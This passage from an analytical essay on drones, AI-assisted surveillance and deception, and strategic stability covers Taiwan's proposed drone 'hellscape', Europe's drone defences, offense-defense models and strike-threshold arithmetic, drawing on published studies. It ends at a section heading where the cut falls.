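Carriers weaken this reassurance because they can bring short-range drones close to distant targets. The drones that hit Russia's bombers in June 2025 had short ranges, but Ukraine had trucked them close to the bases. Small Wars Journal describes a Chinese drone "mothership", the Jiu Tian, that can fly 7,000 km and release up to 100 attack drones. A rival therefore has to watch the trucks, ships and aircraft that could carry drones, but it cannot watch every truck.

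Hiding drones in vans protects them but can alarm a rival, which cannot tell whether the vans are being held in case of an invasion or are about to be driven to the border. A state could compromise by publishing how many drones it has and what they can do, and keeping only their locations secret. Nuclear powers already do something similar with missile submarines.

Drones can therefore fall into any of Jervis's four cases. Short-range drones that stay near their owner's coast come closest to the doubly stable case. Small drones hidden in shipping containers rely on surprise and look like ordinary freight, so they are close to the doubly dangerous case if they can destroy an expensive air force.

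### How denial changes the strike threshold

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, rather than by threatening to punish it afterwards. Autonomous mass, meaning large numbers of cheap, expendable autonomous systems, suits this purpose because it can inflict heavy losses on an invading force without threatening the invader's homeland.

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on a potential attacker's strike threshold. As before, *a* is the potential attacker's loss from a war it starts, *b* its loss from a war the other side starts, and *w* its loss from waiting if no attack comes.

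| Potential attacker's situation | *a* | *b* | *w* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears an attack; the other side has few drones | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fears an attack; the other side has short-range drones | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fears an attack; the other side's drones can also hit its territory | 80 | 160 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wants territory; the other side has few drones | 40 | 100 | 50 | Below zero |
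| Wants territory; the other side has short-range drones | 70 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |

Short-range drones raise *a* from 40 to 70, which raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.70. An attacker would lose even more against longer-range drones, but these also raise *b*, because a war started by their owner would now do more damage, and the threshold falls to 0.50. The potential attacker may also think it is now more likely to be attacked.

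In the last two rows, the government counts leaving the territory under someone else's control as a loss of 50. Short-range drones raise the loss from invading above 50, so wanting the territory is no longer enough reason to attack. If the government counted leaving the territory as a loss of 80, the same drones would not deter it.

### Taiwan's "hellscape"

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the region, said in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, argue that Taiwan is better placed than the United States to do this. American drones launched from outside Taiwan would need longer ranges, so they would cost more and be fewer in number.

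The plan assumes that China would begin with a bombardment that Taiwan could not stop. Small mobile units would hide until the invasion fleet was crossing, then attack it in four zones. Between 80 and 40 km from the coast, long-range drones, drone boats and underwater drones would attack any ship they met, because Taiwan could not count on having the communications to pick out the most valuable ones. Between 40 and 5 km, drones would lay mines and attack landing craft as these slowed to avoid the mines. Over the last 5 km, which might take a landing craft about ten minutes, soldiers who could see their targets would use small drones, rockets and missiles. Troops who reached the beach would face more mines and drones at its few exits.

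Taiwan could prevent a large landing without sinking the whole fleet. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, so landing 100,000 would take six trips. If the fleet lost a fifth of its remaining ships after each landing, it could never land more than 95,000 in total. This calculation leaves out troops arriving by air and the civilian ships that China plans to use, but it shows why damage early in an invasion matters so much.

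Available estimates suggest that drones would need substantial support from conventional weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles fired together might damage ten ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. China has more than 140 major surface warships. If every salvo did equally well, damaging 140 ships would take 1,400 drones and 700 missiles, or about 5,600 drones without missiles. Later salvos might do better as the ships ran out of interceptors, or worse as China found the launchers. *De l’Ukraine au détroit de Taïwan* (2026) likewise argues that Taiwan should combine drones with conventional weapons rather than replace one with the other.

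Published wargames give the idea qualified support. *Swarms over the Strait* (CNAS, 2024), which drew on a tabletop exercise about an American war to defend Taiwan, concluded that drones would be critical to several of the main missions, but described them as an evolution of existing ways of fighting and not yet a revolution. In a CSIS wargame published in 2023 and run 24 times, China's invasion usually failed when the United States and Japan fought alongside Taiwan, but succeeded when Taiwan fought alone. Those games did not test a hellscape defence. Pettyjohn and Campbell designed theirs to work without American help, and they recommend that Taiwan test and refine it.

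### Would these drones threaten China?

Many of the hellscape weapons could not reach the Chinese mainland from Taiwan's main island, but some could. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the width of the strait at 170 km.

| Weapon | Where it would fight | Suggested range | Could it reach the mainland? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Last 5 km and the beach | A few kilometres | No |
| Medium-range attack drones | 5 to 40 km offshore | 50 to 100 km | No |
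| Long-range attack drones | 40 to 80 km offshore | At least 300 km | Yes |
| Drone boats | 40 to 80 km offshore | About 750 km | Yes, including ports |

The longer ranges have defensive uses. Drones with fuel to spare can take off from anywhere on the island, circle while they look for targets and approach from several directions. Drone boats could set out from the east coast, where China would have more trouble finding them. Chinese planners would still see weapons that could hit ports and air bases, and they could not inspect the software that kept them near Taiwan.

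Whether a drone looks defensive also depends on where it is based. Taiwan governs the Kinmen islands, which are only a few kilometres from the Chinese coast. A small drone based there could reach the mainland, though it could not from a beach near Taipei.

Taiwan could leave out the long-range weapons to reassure China, but it would then lose the first of its four zones. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show that its motives are peaceful. A smaller step would be to keep long-range drones away from Kinmen and equip some of them only to attack ships.

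Reassurance may also fail to address China's main concern, which is that Taiwan will become permanently separate. Chinese leaders have little reason to fear a Taiwanese invasion, but an effective defence would make separation easier even if no drone could cross the strait. Jervis's doubly stable case reassures states that accept the status quo, which China does not. Short-range drones can still make an invasion less attractive, even though they would leave China dissatisfied with the status quo.

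The security dilemma is more relevant to the United States and China, since each could seriously damage the other's forces. If American forces tried to create the hellscape from Japan or the Philippines, their drones would need to fly much farther and could threaten more of China. If Taiwan operated short-range drones instead, China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

### Has Taiwan bought enough drones?

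Taiwan is still far from having the force this strategy needs. Hanacek and Richards wrote in August 2026 that Taiwan had pledged to buy almost 50,000 drones over three years and to make 180,000 a year by 2028. It was making only 8,000 to 10,000 a year, so output would have to grow about twentyfold. Taiwan is also trying to avoid Chinese parts, which makes its drones more expensive.

President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about US$40 billion. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, about NT$900 billion of that was for American weapons and NT$300 billion for Taiwanese ones. They want Taiwan to spend more on locally built drones and less on expensive equipment such as fighter jets. They also found little sign in public sources that Taiwan was planning for drone boats, underwater drones or interceptors. Taiwan mostly thought of drones as a way to find targets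 and to attack troops and vehicles at short range.

In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda conclude that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by increasing an invader's losses and complicating its logistics, but only if procurement is affordable, production is resilient and Taiwan can cope with Chinese countermeasures. China can also buy drones, and Cogan and Panda think the balance in the strait keeps changing as both sides adapt. If they are right, Taiwan cannot secure a lasting advantage by reaching a fixed number of drones.

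### Europe's drone defences

European governments have a similar problem along a much longer border. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and the European Commission began promoting a "drone wall" on the EU's eastern side. It later renamed the project the European Drone Defence Initiative. Under an October 2025 plan, the system was to start working by the end of 2026 and be complete a year later.

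A network of sensors, jammers and interceptors is about as defensive as a military system can be. Jervis counts warning systems and barriers as purely defensive because they cannot occupy anyone's territory. Cheap interceptors are also practical. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the Surveyor, a $15,000 interceptor drone, has shot down thousands of Russian Geran attack drones. During the 2026 war with Iran, Gulf states tried to buy Ukraine's low-cost interceptors instead of American Patriot missiles, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *A Cost Too High to Protect the Sky* (2026).

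However, besides interception, the European plan also called for drones that could strike ground targets. There are good defensive reasons for this, since destroying a launcher is often easier than shooting down everything it launches, but the launchers would probably be in Russia or Belarus.

Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, shows how each side can see the other's drones as offensive. CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* describes a scenario in which Russia launches a swarm from there to harass the Baltic countries. In July 2025, General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army in Europe, presented plans for a "deterrence line" on NATO's eastern flank that would rely heavily on uncrewed systems. He also said that NATO could take down Kaliningrad's defences from the ground faster than ever before. A senior Russian legislator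 replied that an attack on Kaliningrad would be an attack on Russia and mentioned its nuclear doctrine. Russian officials often make such threats, but the general made this one more likely by describing an offensive use for forces whose stated purpose was to deter.

In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) urge the alliance to adopt swarms quickly, as Ukraine has. NATO could do this and still limit Russia's alarm by putting short-range drones and interceptors near the border and keeping long-range drones farther back. The long-range drones could still reach Russia, but moving them forward would give Russia some warning.

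### Could swarms restore the offensive?

The case for denial assumes that drones help defenders more than attackers. The war in Ukraine seems to support this assumption, because drones make any large group of troops or vehicles easy to find and hit. Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, compares the effect of robotic mass with the start of the First World War, when armies built to move were digging trenches within months. But that stalemate ended in 1918, after armies had learned to combine artillery, infantry, tanks and aircraft more effectively.

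*The Art of Swarming*, a CSIS report from October (Jensen, 2026), argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear concept for using them, and explores how US forces could use swarms in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. In an earlier commentary, *Send In the Swarm*, Jensen recommended swarms as a low-cost way to help Ukraine defend its territory by attacking Russian artillery. The two arguments are compatible, but they show why a rival might not be reassured when a government calls its swarms defensive.

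Zachary Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, doubts that autonomy has a single effect, because armies can add it to almost any weapon. Cheap swarms could destroy air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft, but better software could also improve those defences. Defenders might benefit more, he argues, because they can prepare the ground to confuse an attacker's machines, and because their own weapons don't have to move, which can make them cheaper. Machines can also perform badly far from home, as Russia's Uran-9 robotic vehicle did in Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its weapons while moving. But Kallenborn thinks governments may start wars more readily if they can risk machines instead of soldiers.

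His argument about reliability is probably weaker now than when he wrote it, because Ukraine and Russia have both improved their drones' onboard targeting. Whether his argument about mobility holds depends on the place. Mines near a Taiwanese beach can stay in place, but a state that has lost territory needs mobile weapons to retake it.

### What happens as both sides buy more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the balance changes when attacker and defender both add forces. In their model of a ground invasion, the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates at a few points. Only a limited number of forces can fit at one point, and the attacker needs a local advantage to break through.

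The table adapts their model to drones. The assumptions are that both sides have the same number of drones, the border has ten sectors, no more than 1,000 drones can operate usefully in one sector, and each defending drone destroys two attackers.

| Drones on each side | Defending drones per sector | Attacking drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
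| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

With 2,000 drones on each side, for example, the attacker sends 1,000 into each of two sectors. The 200 defending drones in each sector destroy 400 attackers, so 600 get through in each. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 drones on each side helps the attacker, because it can exploit more weak points. Beyond 3,000, more drones help the defender, because its weak points disappear.

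The result depends on how many places need defending. With only five sectors, 2,500 drones on each side would be enough to stop every attacker. This helps Taiwan, which has few beaches suitable for a large landing. NATO has a harder task because Finland's border with Russia alone is about 1,340 km long.

Two sides that are both building defences could therefore pass through a dangerous period before they become safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this pattern plausible for swarms but far from certain. The defender would have to be able to fill the air around a target with drones. They think this is more feasible than with interceptor missiles because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. For missile defence, they expect the attacker to keep benefiting as both sides add missiles and interceptors. If interceptors stop 80 percent of the missiles they engage, two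 missiles get through when each side fires 10, and 20 get through when each side fires 100.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine show how an attacker can use growing numbers of missiles and drones. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* counted 157 large coordinated waves since September 2022. The average wave grew from about 100 weapons early on to nearly 300 in 2025, and the shortest gap between major waves fell to two days. But these attacks mostly served to punish Ukraine and did not let Russian troops break through quickly, so they are poor evidence that swarms make conquest easier.

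Air defences have also held up better than some early accounts of drone warfare suggested. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) used research into radar and signal processing to examine whether drones could defeat current and future air defences, and challenged the common view that drones had given attackers the advantage. It appeared before Russia and Iran had launched cheap drones by the thousand, and a defence that can shoot down each drone may still run out of interceptors. The spread of $15,000 interceptors since then suggests that defenders can solve part of that problem.

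Experts have struggled before to judge whether new weapons favour attack or defence. Jervis recalls that after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence. Later studies cast doubt on this, and by 1978 he thought no firm judgement was possible. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, focuses more on how cheap, precise weapons make it dangerous to concentrate forces than on whether drones favour attack or defence. This danger is greater for an invasion fleet than for a dispersed defender, but a defender that had to mass troops for a counterattack would face it too.

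### Would an attacker move before the defences are ready?

A visible build-up can tempt an attacker to strike before it is complete. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, China's leader, Xi Jinping, has said he expects his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. They describe 2027 as an internal benchmark, so it is not a date for an invasion. But Taiwan's target of 180,000 drones a year is for 2028, so China's forces could be ready before Taiwan meets it.

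Suppose China would lose 40 units by invading now and 70 by invading once Taiwan's drones were ready. If Chinese leaders thought war was certain eventually, they would do better to attack now. If they thought the chance was 50 percent, the expected loss from waiting would be 35, so they would do better to wait. The expected losses are equal when the chance of a later war is about 57 percent. This calculation leaves out anything China might gain or lose from controlling Taiwan sooner.

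Two things make an early attack less tempting. China's preparations are incomplete, particularly its supply of landing craft, so it might lose more than 40 by attacking now. If the loss were 60, war would have to be about 86 percent likely before attacking now looked better than waiting. Chinese leaders may also expect their advantage to grow despite Taiwan's drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the overall military balance is moving in Beijing's favour, which would give China a reason to wait.

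Taiwan can reduce the danger by first buying the weapons it can use soonest. Mines, decoys and short-range drones make an invasion harder as soon as trained units have them, whereas a factory due to open in 2028 adds nothing until then. If Taiwan used such purchases to raise the current cost from 40 to 55, China would do better to attack early only if the chance of a later war exceeded about 79 percent, up from 57. Announcing an ambitious target years in advance increases the danger, because China learns that an invasion will become harder, but invading now is no harder than before.

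## Does constant surveillance reduce the fear of surprise attack?

An invasion fleet takes weeks to assemble, so a government that can constantly watch the enemy's ports has less reason to fear a surprise landing. It can wait while the ports are quiet, and if they fill with ships, it has time to disperse its own forces. In the strike-threshold rule, surveillance therefore lowers *p*, the believed chance of an enemy attack, and *b*, the loss from a war the enemy starts.

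But the same satellites, drones and software can also find the enemy's missiles and submarines. The enemy may then fear a disarming strike, which raises its *b*. Schelling (2005, first published in 1960) wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* that whether to ban or encourage reconnaissance satellites might depend on whether they would mainly warn defenders or mainly find targets for attackers. He added that a friendly warning satellite might look like a "vicious targeting aid" a year later.

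Drones and AI have made surveillance more continuous. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, contrasts snapshots with the streams of data that long-endurance drones and unattended ground sensors can provide. A stream shows what a base does in an ordinary week, which helps analysts recognise an unusual one. It also shows which roads the missile launchers use and where they stop.

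### How much should a government trust an alarm?

If attacks are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate warning system are false. Suppose the enemy prepares to attack in 1 week out of 1,000, and the system detects 99 percent of real preparations but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, it will give about one correct alarm and ten false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is only about 9 percent.

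That is far below the baseline strike threshold of 40 percent, so the government should investigate rather than attack. In a week with no alarm, the chance that the enemy is preparing to attack falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000.

In a crisis, the same system can have the opposite effect, because real preparations become more likely:

| How often the enemy prepares to attack | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance that the enemy is preparing if there is no alarm |
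|---|---|---|
| 1 week in 1,000 | 9 percent | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 week in 100 | 50 percent | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 week in 10 | 92 percent | 1 in 890 |

If the government believes that the enemy prepares to attack in more than about 1 week in 150, an alarm takes it past the 40 percent threshold. Nobody can measure how often this happens, so two officials who see the same alarm could reasonably disagree about what to do.

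False alarms also become more common in a crisis, because a frightened enemy moves its forces for defensive reasons. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1 to 20 percent, only about 35 percent of alarms in the last row of the table would be real.

A second warning system can make it much easier to tell real alarms from false ones. In the peacetime example, if two equally accurate systems raise an alarm in the same week, the chance that the alarm is real rises from 9 to 91 percent. This assumes that the systems make unrelated mistakes, but two AI programs trained on the same satellite images would probably make many of the same ones.

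People may also trust an alarm more than they should. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites experiments in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not pointed out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. An officer who makes the same mistake might treat a 9 percent chance of an attack as near certainty.

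### Could a state find and destroy every mobile launcher?

Nuclear forces can survive a first strike if they are in hardened shelters, if the enemy can't find them, or if there are too many to destroy. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardened shelters less effective. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. States therefore depend more on hiding their forces, just as sensors are getting better at finding them.

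A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of the other side's weapons. If a state has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 percent. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99 percent raises the chance of destroying all 50 to about 61 percent. These figures assume that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others.

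| Number of launchers | 90 percent chance of destroying each | 95 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| 50 | 0.5 percent | 8 percent | 61 percent |
| 200 | Near zero | Near zero | 13 percent |

The outcomes might not be independent. If the tracking system has a 95 percent chance of working perfectly and a 5 percent chance of failing completely, each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the attacker now has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 50.

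Press describes a long-running disagreement about how much risk of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Optimists think that even a small chance of losing a city or two would deter almost any leader. By that standard, an attacker with a 61 percent chance of complete success should still be deterred by the 39 percent chance of falling short. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work even on a desperate leader in the middle of a war.

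The strike threshold helps explain the pessimists' worry. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, an average of 2.5 would survive. If the attacker's losses were proportional to the number of surviving launchers, *a* would be a twentieth of *b*. The threshold would then be only 5 percent, assuming that waiting itself did no harm. The real threshold would be much higher, because the first few warheads to hit cities would do a disproportionate share of the harm. But a leader convinced that nuclear war is coming anyway might prefer to face two or three launchers rather than 50.

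Horowitz doubts that attackers could get close to these success rates. The attacker has to send a launcher's location to its weapons, and they have to arrive before the launcher moves. A launcher that drives at 40 km an hour can be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square km. After five minutes, the area would be about 35 square km. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas.

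Continuous tracking solves this problem only if the weapon can receive updates in flight. Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally do not rely on outside signals for guidance, partly because an enemy could use the connection to interfere with them. Conventional weapons often use such signals, so they may be better suited to hunting launchers, although each destroys a much smaller area.

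Past attempts to find mobile launchers support the sceptics. Lieber and Press acknowledge that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but argue that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing have since made the job easier. However, US intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers survived five weeks of bombing in 2026. A nuclear-armed state would have launched its missiles long before then.

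These hunts may still alarm nuclear powers. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that the techniques are spreading to the nuclear arena. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but think smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The table supports this distinction. Chernavskikh and Palayer also think China's nuclear build-up is probably partly due to fear of increasingly autonomous American conventional forces.

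A tracking system does not have to work to cause this fear, as Johnson argued about drone swarms. Geist and Lohn make the same point in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), which draws on three RAND workshops with AI and nuclear experts. They add that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than an effective one. One possible reason is that its target still has time to build more missiles or put them on higher alert.

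### Are submarines still safe?

Submarines have not always deserved their reputation for being more survivable than mobile launchers. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War. Press adds that the Soviet Union often did not know how vulnerable its submarines were. A submarine crew may not notice that another submarine is following it, whereas damage to a silo is visible.

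The Soviet case also shows that a force can be vulnerable without its leaders being afraid. Soviet leaders wrongly thought their submarines were safe, so the submarines' vulnerability gave them no reason to launch early. But if they had discovered the truth during a crisis, they might have become frightened very quickly.

Besides the underwater drones that Johnson discusses, Horowitz considers fixed sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. AI could help recognise a submarine's sound or decide where to search. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research project, tried to train software to outperform people at tracking.

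His objections are mostly about the limits set by physics and cost, which better software doesn't remove. Small drones have limited batteries and sensors, and it is hard to send messages through water. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors.

Press replies that sceptics tend to assess each new sensor separately, but a navy would use many kinds together. The United States spent decades learning where Soviet submarines went, placing sensors along their routes and practising how to follow them. AI could improve each of those steps even if no single drone could follow a submarine across an ocean.

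Horowitz also acknowledges that technology may progress faster than his argument assumes. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers predicted on average that AI would take about 45 years to conduct mathematical research, but it took less than ten. The Substack essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could make it affordable to build satellite networks that track launchers and submarines. This is speculative, since cheaper design work would not necessarily make the satellites cheap to build and launch.

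Press thinks that states can keep a secure deterrent if they have several kinds of nuclear forces. An attacker would then have to find the submarines, track the launchers and destroy the silos at about the same time. He adds that a state with varied forces has less need to assume the worst when a warning is ambiguous. In the rule, such a state has a lower *b* and therefore a higher threshold, so an alarm that would make a vulnerable state strike might only make the state with varied forces look more closely.

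### AI can also help forces hide

RAND's 2026 report on AI and future warfare challenges the assumption that better sensors and software will make the battlefield transparent. According to ScienceBlog, it describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. These systems could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move real forces when satellites are not overhead, and deliberately reveal some of those forces to add to the confusion.

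Suppose a state hides its 50 launchers among 450 decoys. An attacker who cannot tell them apart and has 100 weapons will, on average, aim at only 10 real launchers. Even with 500 weapons, the attacker would have to use 450 of them on decoys.

The report also gives a mathematical reason why finders may struggle. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Many NP-hard problems have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice, but a disarming strike needs a nearly perfect solution, and the hider can deliberately make the problem difficult. More computing power also cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

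AI might learn to recognise decoys, but the side hiding its forces can interfere with that learning. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) suggests that a military could add the telltale flaws of fake signals to its real ones, so that the enemy's software would have few clean examples to learn from. At one of Geist and Lohn's workshops, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces, while a group that included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes thought states could fool it.

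Deception makes a second-strike force safer, but it also helps hide preparations for an attack. A state that fears both its enemy's missiles and army may therefore want to deceive its enemy without being deceived itself.

An attacker can also use deception to cause false alarms until the defender stops responding. In the peacetime example, raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent reduces the chance that an alarm is real from 9 to 2 percent. Egypt did something similar without AI in 1973, when it held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel went on a costly alert in May for an attack that never came, and in October its intelligence mistook the real preparations for another exercise until the last moment.

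Military officials already worry about this aspect of deception. Tucker (2026) reports a Special Operations leader's warning about it in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Probasco (2026) argues in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. A warning system that learns what is normal from months of surveillance would be an obvious target.

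### What Russia's build-up in 2022 did and didn't reveal

Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine were probably the most closely watched in history. From November 2021, commercial satellite photos showed troops and vehicles gathering near the border. By 18 February 2022, the United States estimated that Russia had as many as 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine. Russia said it was holding exercises and had no plans to invade.

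Governments agreed much more about the troops' presence than about their purpose. The United States and Britain, which also had secret intelligence about Russia's plans, warned that an invasion was likely. French intelligence thought Russia would choose another option because its losses in an invasion would be so great. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. In spring 2021, Russia had massed roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then announced that they were going home, so a bluff had a recent precedent.

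Russia would have needed tanks near the border whether it planned to invade Ukraine or was bluffing, so more pictures of them would not have settled which it was doing. Preparations that would be useful only in a real war are better evidence. In late January 2022, US officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, although a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Even blood supplies and field hospitals, however, can be part of a very thorough bluff.

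AI analysis would probably have had the same difficulty. Chernavskikh and Palayer say that AI is good at solving puzzles, such as working out where a missile will land, but worse at mysteries, such as what a leader intends. *The Illusion of Transparency* argues that surveillance data is not the same as actionable intelligence and that understanding the enemy's intent remains the challenge. There may also be no intention to detect, because the leader may not have decided yet.

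The warning still helped Ukraine, which moved many aircraft and mobile air-defence launchers shortly before the invasion. Moving them helped them survive the first strikes. Surveillance can lower *b* in this way without anyone having to strike first. But the warning did not prevent the war. Russia knew its forces were being watched and attacked anyway, because its plan did not depend on keeping them secret.

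### Has surveillance prevented surprise in Ukraine since then?

The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both achieved surprise since 2022, despite satellites overhead and drones along the front. In September 2022, Ukraine talked openly about an offensive near Kherson in the south, then broke through near Kharkiv in the northeast and recaptured thousands of square kilometres within days. In August 2024, several Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region and caught the border forces unprepared.

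Russia may have seen the Kursk attack coming. According to captured documents that the Guardian reported on the month after the attack, Russian units had warned for months about a possible incursion there. If the documents are genuine, commanders did not act on the warnings, and more sensors would not have fixed that.

Surveillance makes it harder to mass a large force in secret. Russia expected Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive in the south and had months to build minefields and trenches, and the offensive failed to break through. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) finds that cheap precision weapons guided by military and commercial sensors have made deception harder. It recommends that democracies get better at deception, which implies that deception is still possible.

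Attackers have adapted by using forces that are harder to recognise. Constant surveillance of bases and borders offers little protection against smuggled drones like those that Ukraine and Israel used in June 2025. Surveillance may even encourage attackers to invest in small drones, because they can no longer hide a tank division.

Most of the Ukrainian cases involve surprise during a war, when both sides already expect attacks. Israel's attack on Iran is better evidence about how wars begin. It suggests that a state can still open a war with a surprise strike even when its enemy knows war is possible.

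### Does shared imagery reassure more than secret imagery?

Secret surveillance reassures only the government that conducts it. As in Schelling's game about mutual fear, what each side knows about the other's knowledge also matters. Suppose a government's secret satellites show that its rival isn't preparing to attack. If the rival doesn't know the government has seen this, it may still worry that the government will strike out of fear. If both look at the same pictures, each also knows what the other has seen.

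In 1960, Schelling suggested that the superpowers could place observation posts on each other's territory. He also pointed out that ancient rulers who hated and distrusted each other sometimes exchanged spies so that each side received authentic information.

After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel agreed to American surveillance in Sinai. Under a 1975 agreement, the United States photographed the buffer zone from aircraft and gave both governments the results, while American civilians operated sensors near two mountain passes. Neither side attacked the other again, but it is hard to say how much the surveillance contributed, because the two countries also signed a peace treaty in 1979 and received large amounts of American aid.

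The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, and any member could obtain the photos. The United States withdrew in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia withdrew in December 2021, as its troops gathered near Ukraine. Countries are therefore more likely to lose shared surveillance when relations between them are bad.

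A state can buy commercial imagery without its rival's permission. The imagery also helps to persuade governments that distrust secret intelligence, as many had reason to after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. In 2022, journalists and allied governments could use it to check the Russian build-up. But users can lose access. In March 2025, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing. An attacker can also buy images to choose its targets.

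A delay would make shared pictures less useful to an attacker. A day-old photo can show that an army of 100,000 is gathering, because the army will still be there. But a launcher that drives for eight hours at 40 km an hour could be 320 km away by the time the photo is shared. The 1991 START treaty used a similar idea. A limited number of times a year, each side could ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open for satellites to count. This let both sides check the number of launchers without knowing where they would be in a war.

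A government that shares old pictures can still collect live ones in secret, so sharing does more to reduce fear of an invasion than fear of a disarming strike. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) lists three possible responses to better sensors: strengthening deterrence, focusing more on defences, and negotiating to keep second-strike forces viable. Schelling had suggested that the superpowers might agree not to use certain kinds of surveillance, so that each could hide missiles on its railways.

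Such an agreement would be hard to enforce if it restricted what AI does with the data. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops thought it might be easier to monitor and control the platforms that carry the sensors. For example, two states could agree to keep surveillance drones away from areas where the other's missile launchers operate. Each could check this with its own radar, although radar would not show what the other's satellites were photographing.

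## Does a temporary lead tempt a state to attack while it lasts?

A government that expects to grow weaker relative to its rival has a reason to fight now, even if it can see that the rival is not preparing to attack. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls the period before such a shift a window. A window of opportunity is a chance to attack that will soon fade, and a window of vulnerability is a growing inability to defend. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both.

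A first-strike advantage can tempt both sides to attack, but a temporary lead tempts only the side that expects to lose it. That side wants to fight early, while its rival, which expects to grow stronger, wants to put war off.

In the strike-threshold rule, a temporary lead raises *w*, the loss from waiting if no attack comes now. In the baseline case, the government loses 40 in a war it starts and 100 in a war the enemy starts. Suppose waiting carries a 30 percent chance of a later war, in which the weakened government would lose 100. Then *w* is 30, and the threshold falls from 40 to 14 percent. If the chance of a later war is 40 percent, the threshold is zero, so even a slight fear of attack is enough to favor striking first.

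| Chance of a later war | Strike threshold if that war would cost 100 | Strike threshold if it would cost 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 percent | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 20 percent | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 30 percent | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 0.21 |

The decline is smaller in the right-hand column, where the chance of a later war would have to reach about 67 percent for the threshold to fall to zero.

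A change in the number of weapons may not open a window for attack. In Van Evera's example, a state goes from having half as many forces as its rival to twice as many. If an attacker needs three times as many forces as the defender to win, neither side can conquer the other before or after the change.

### Why can't the rising state promise restraint?

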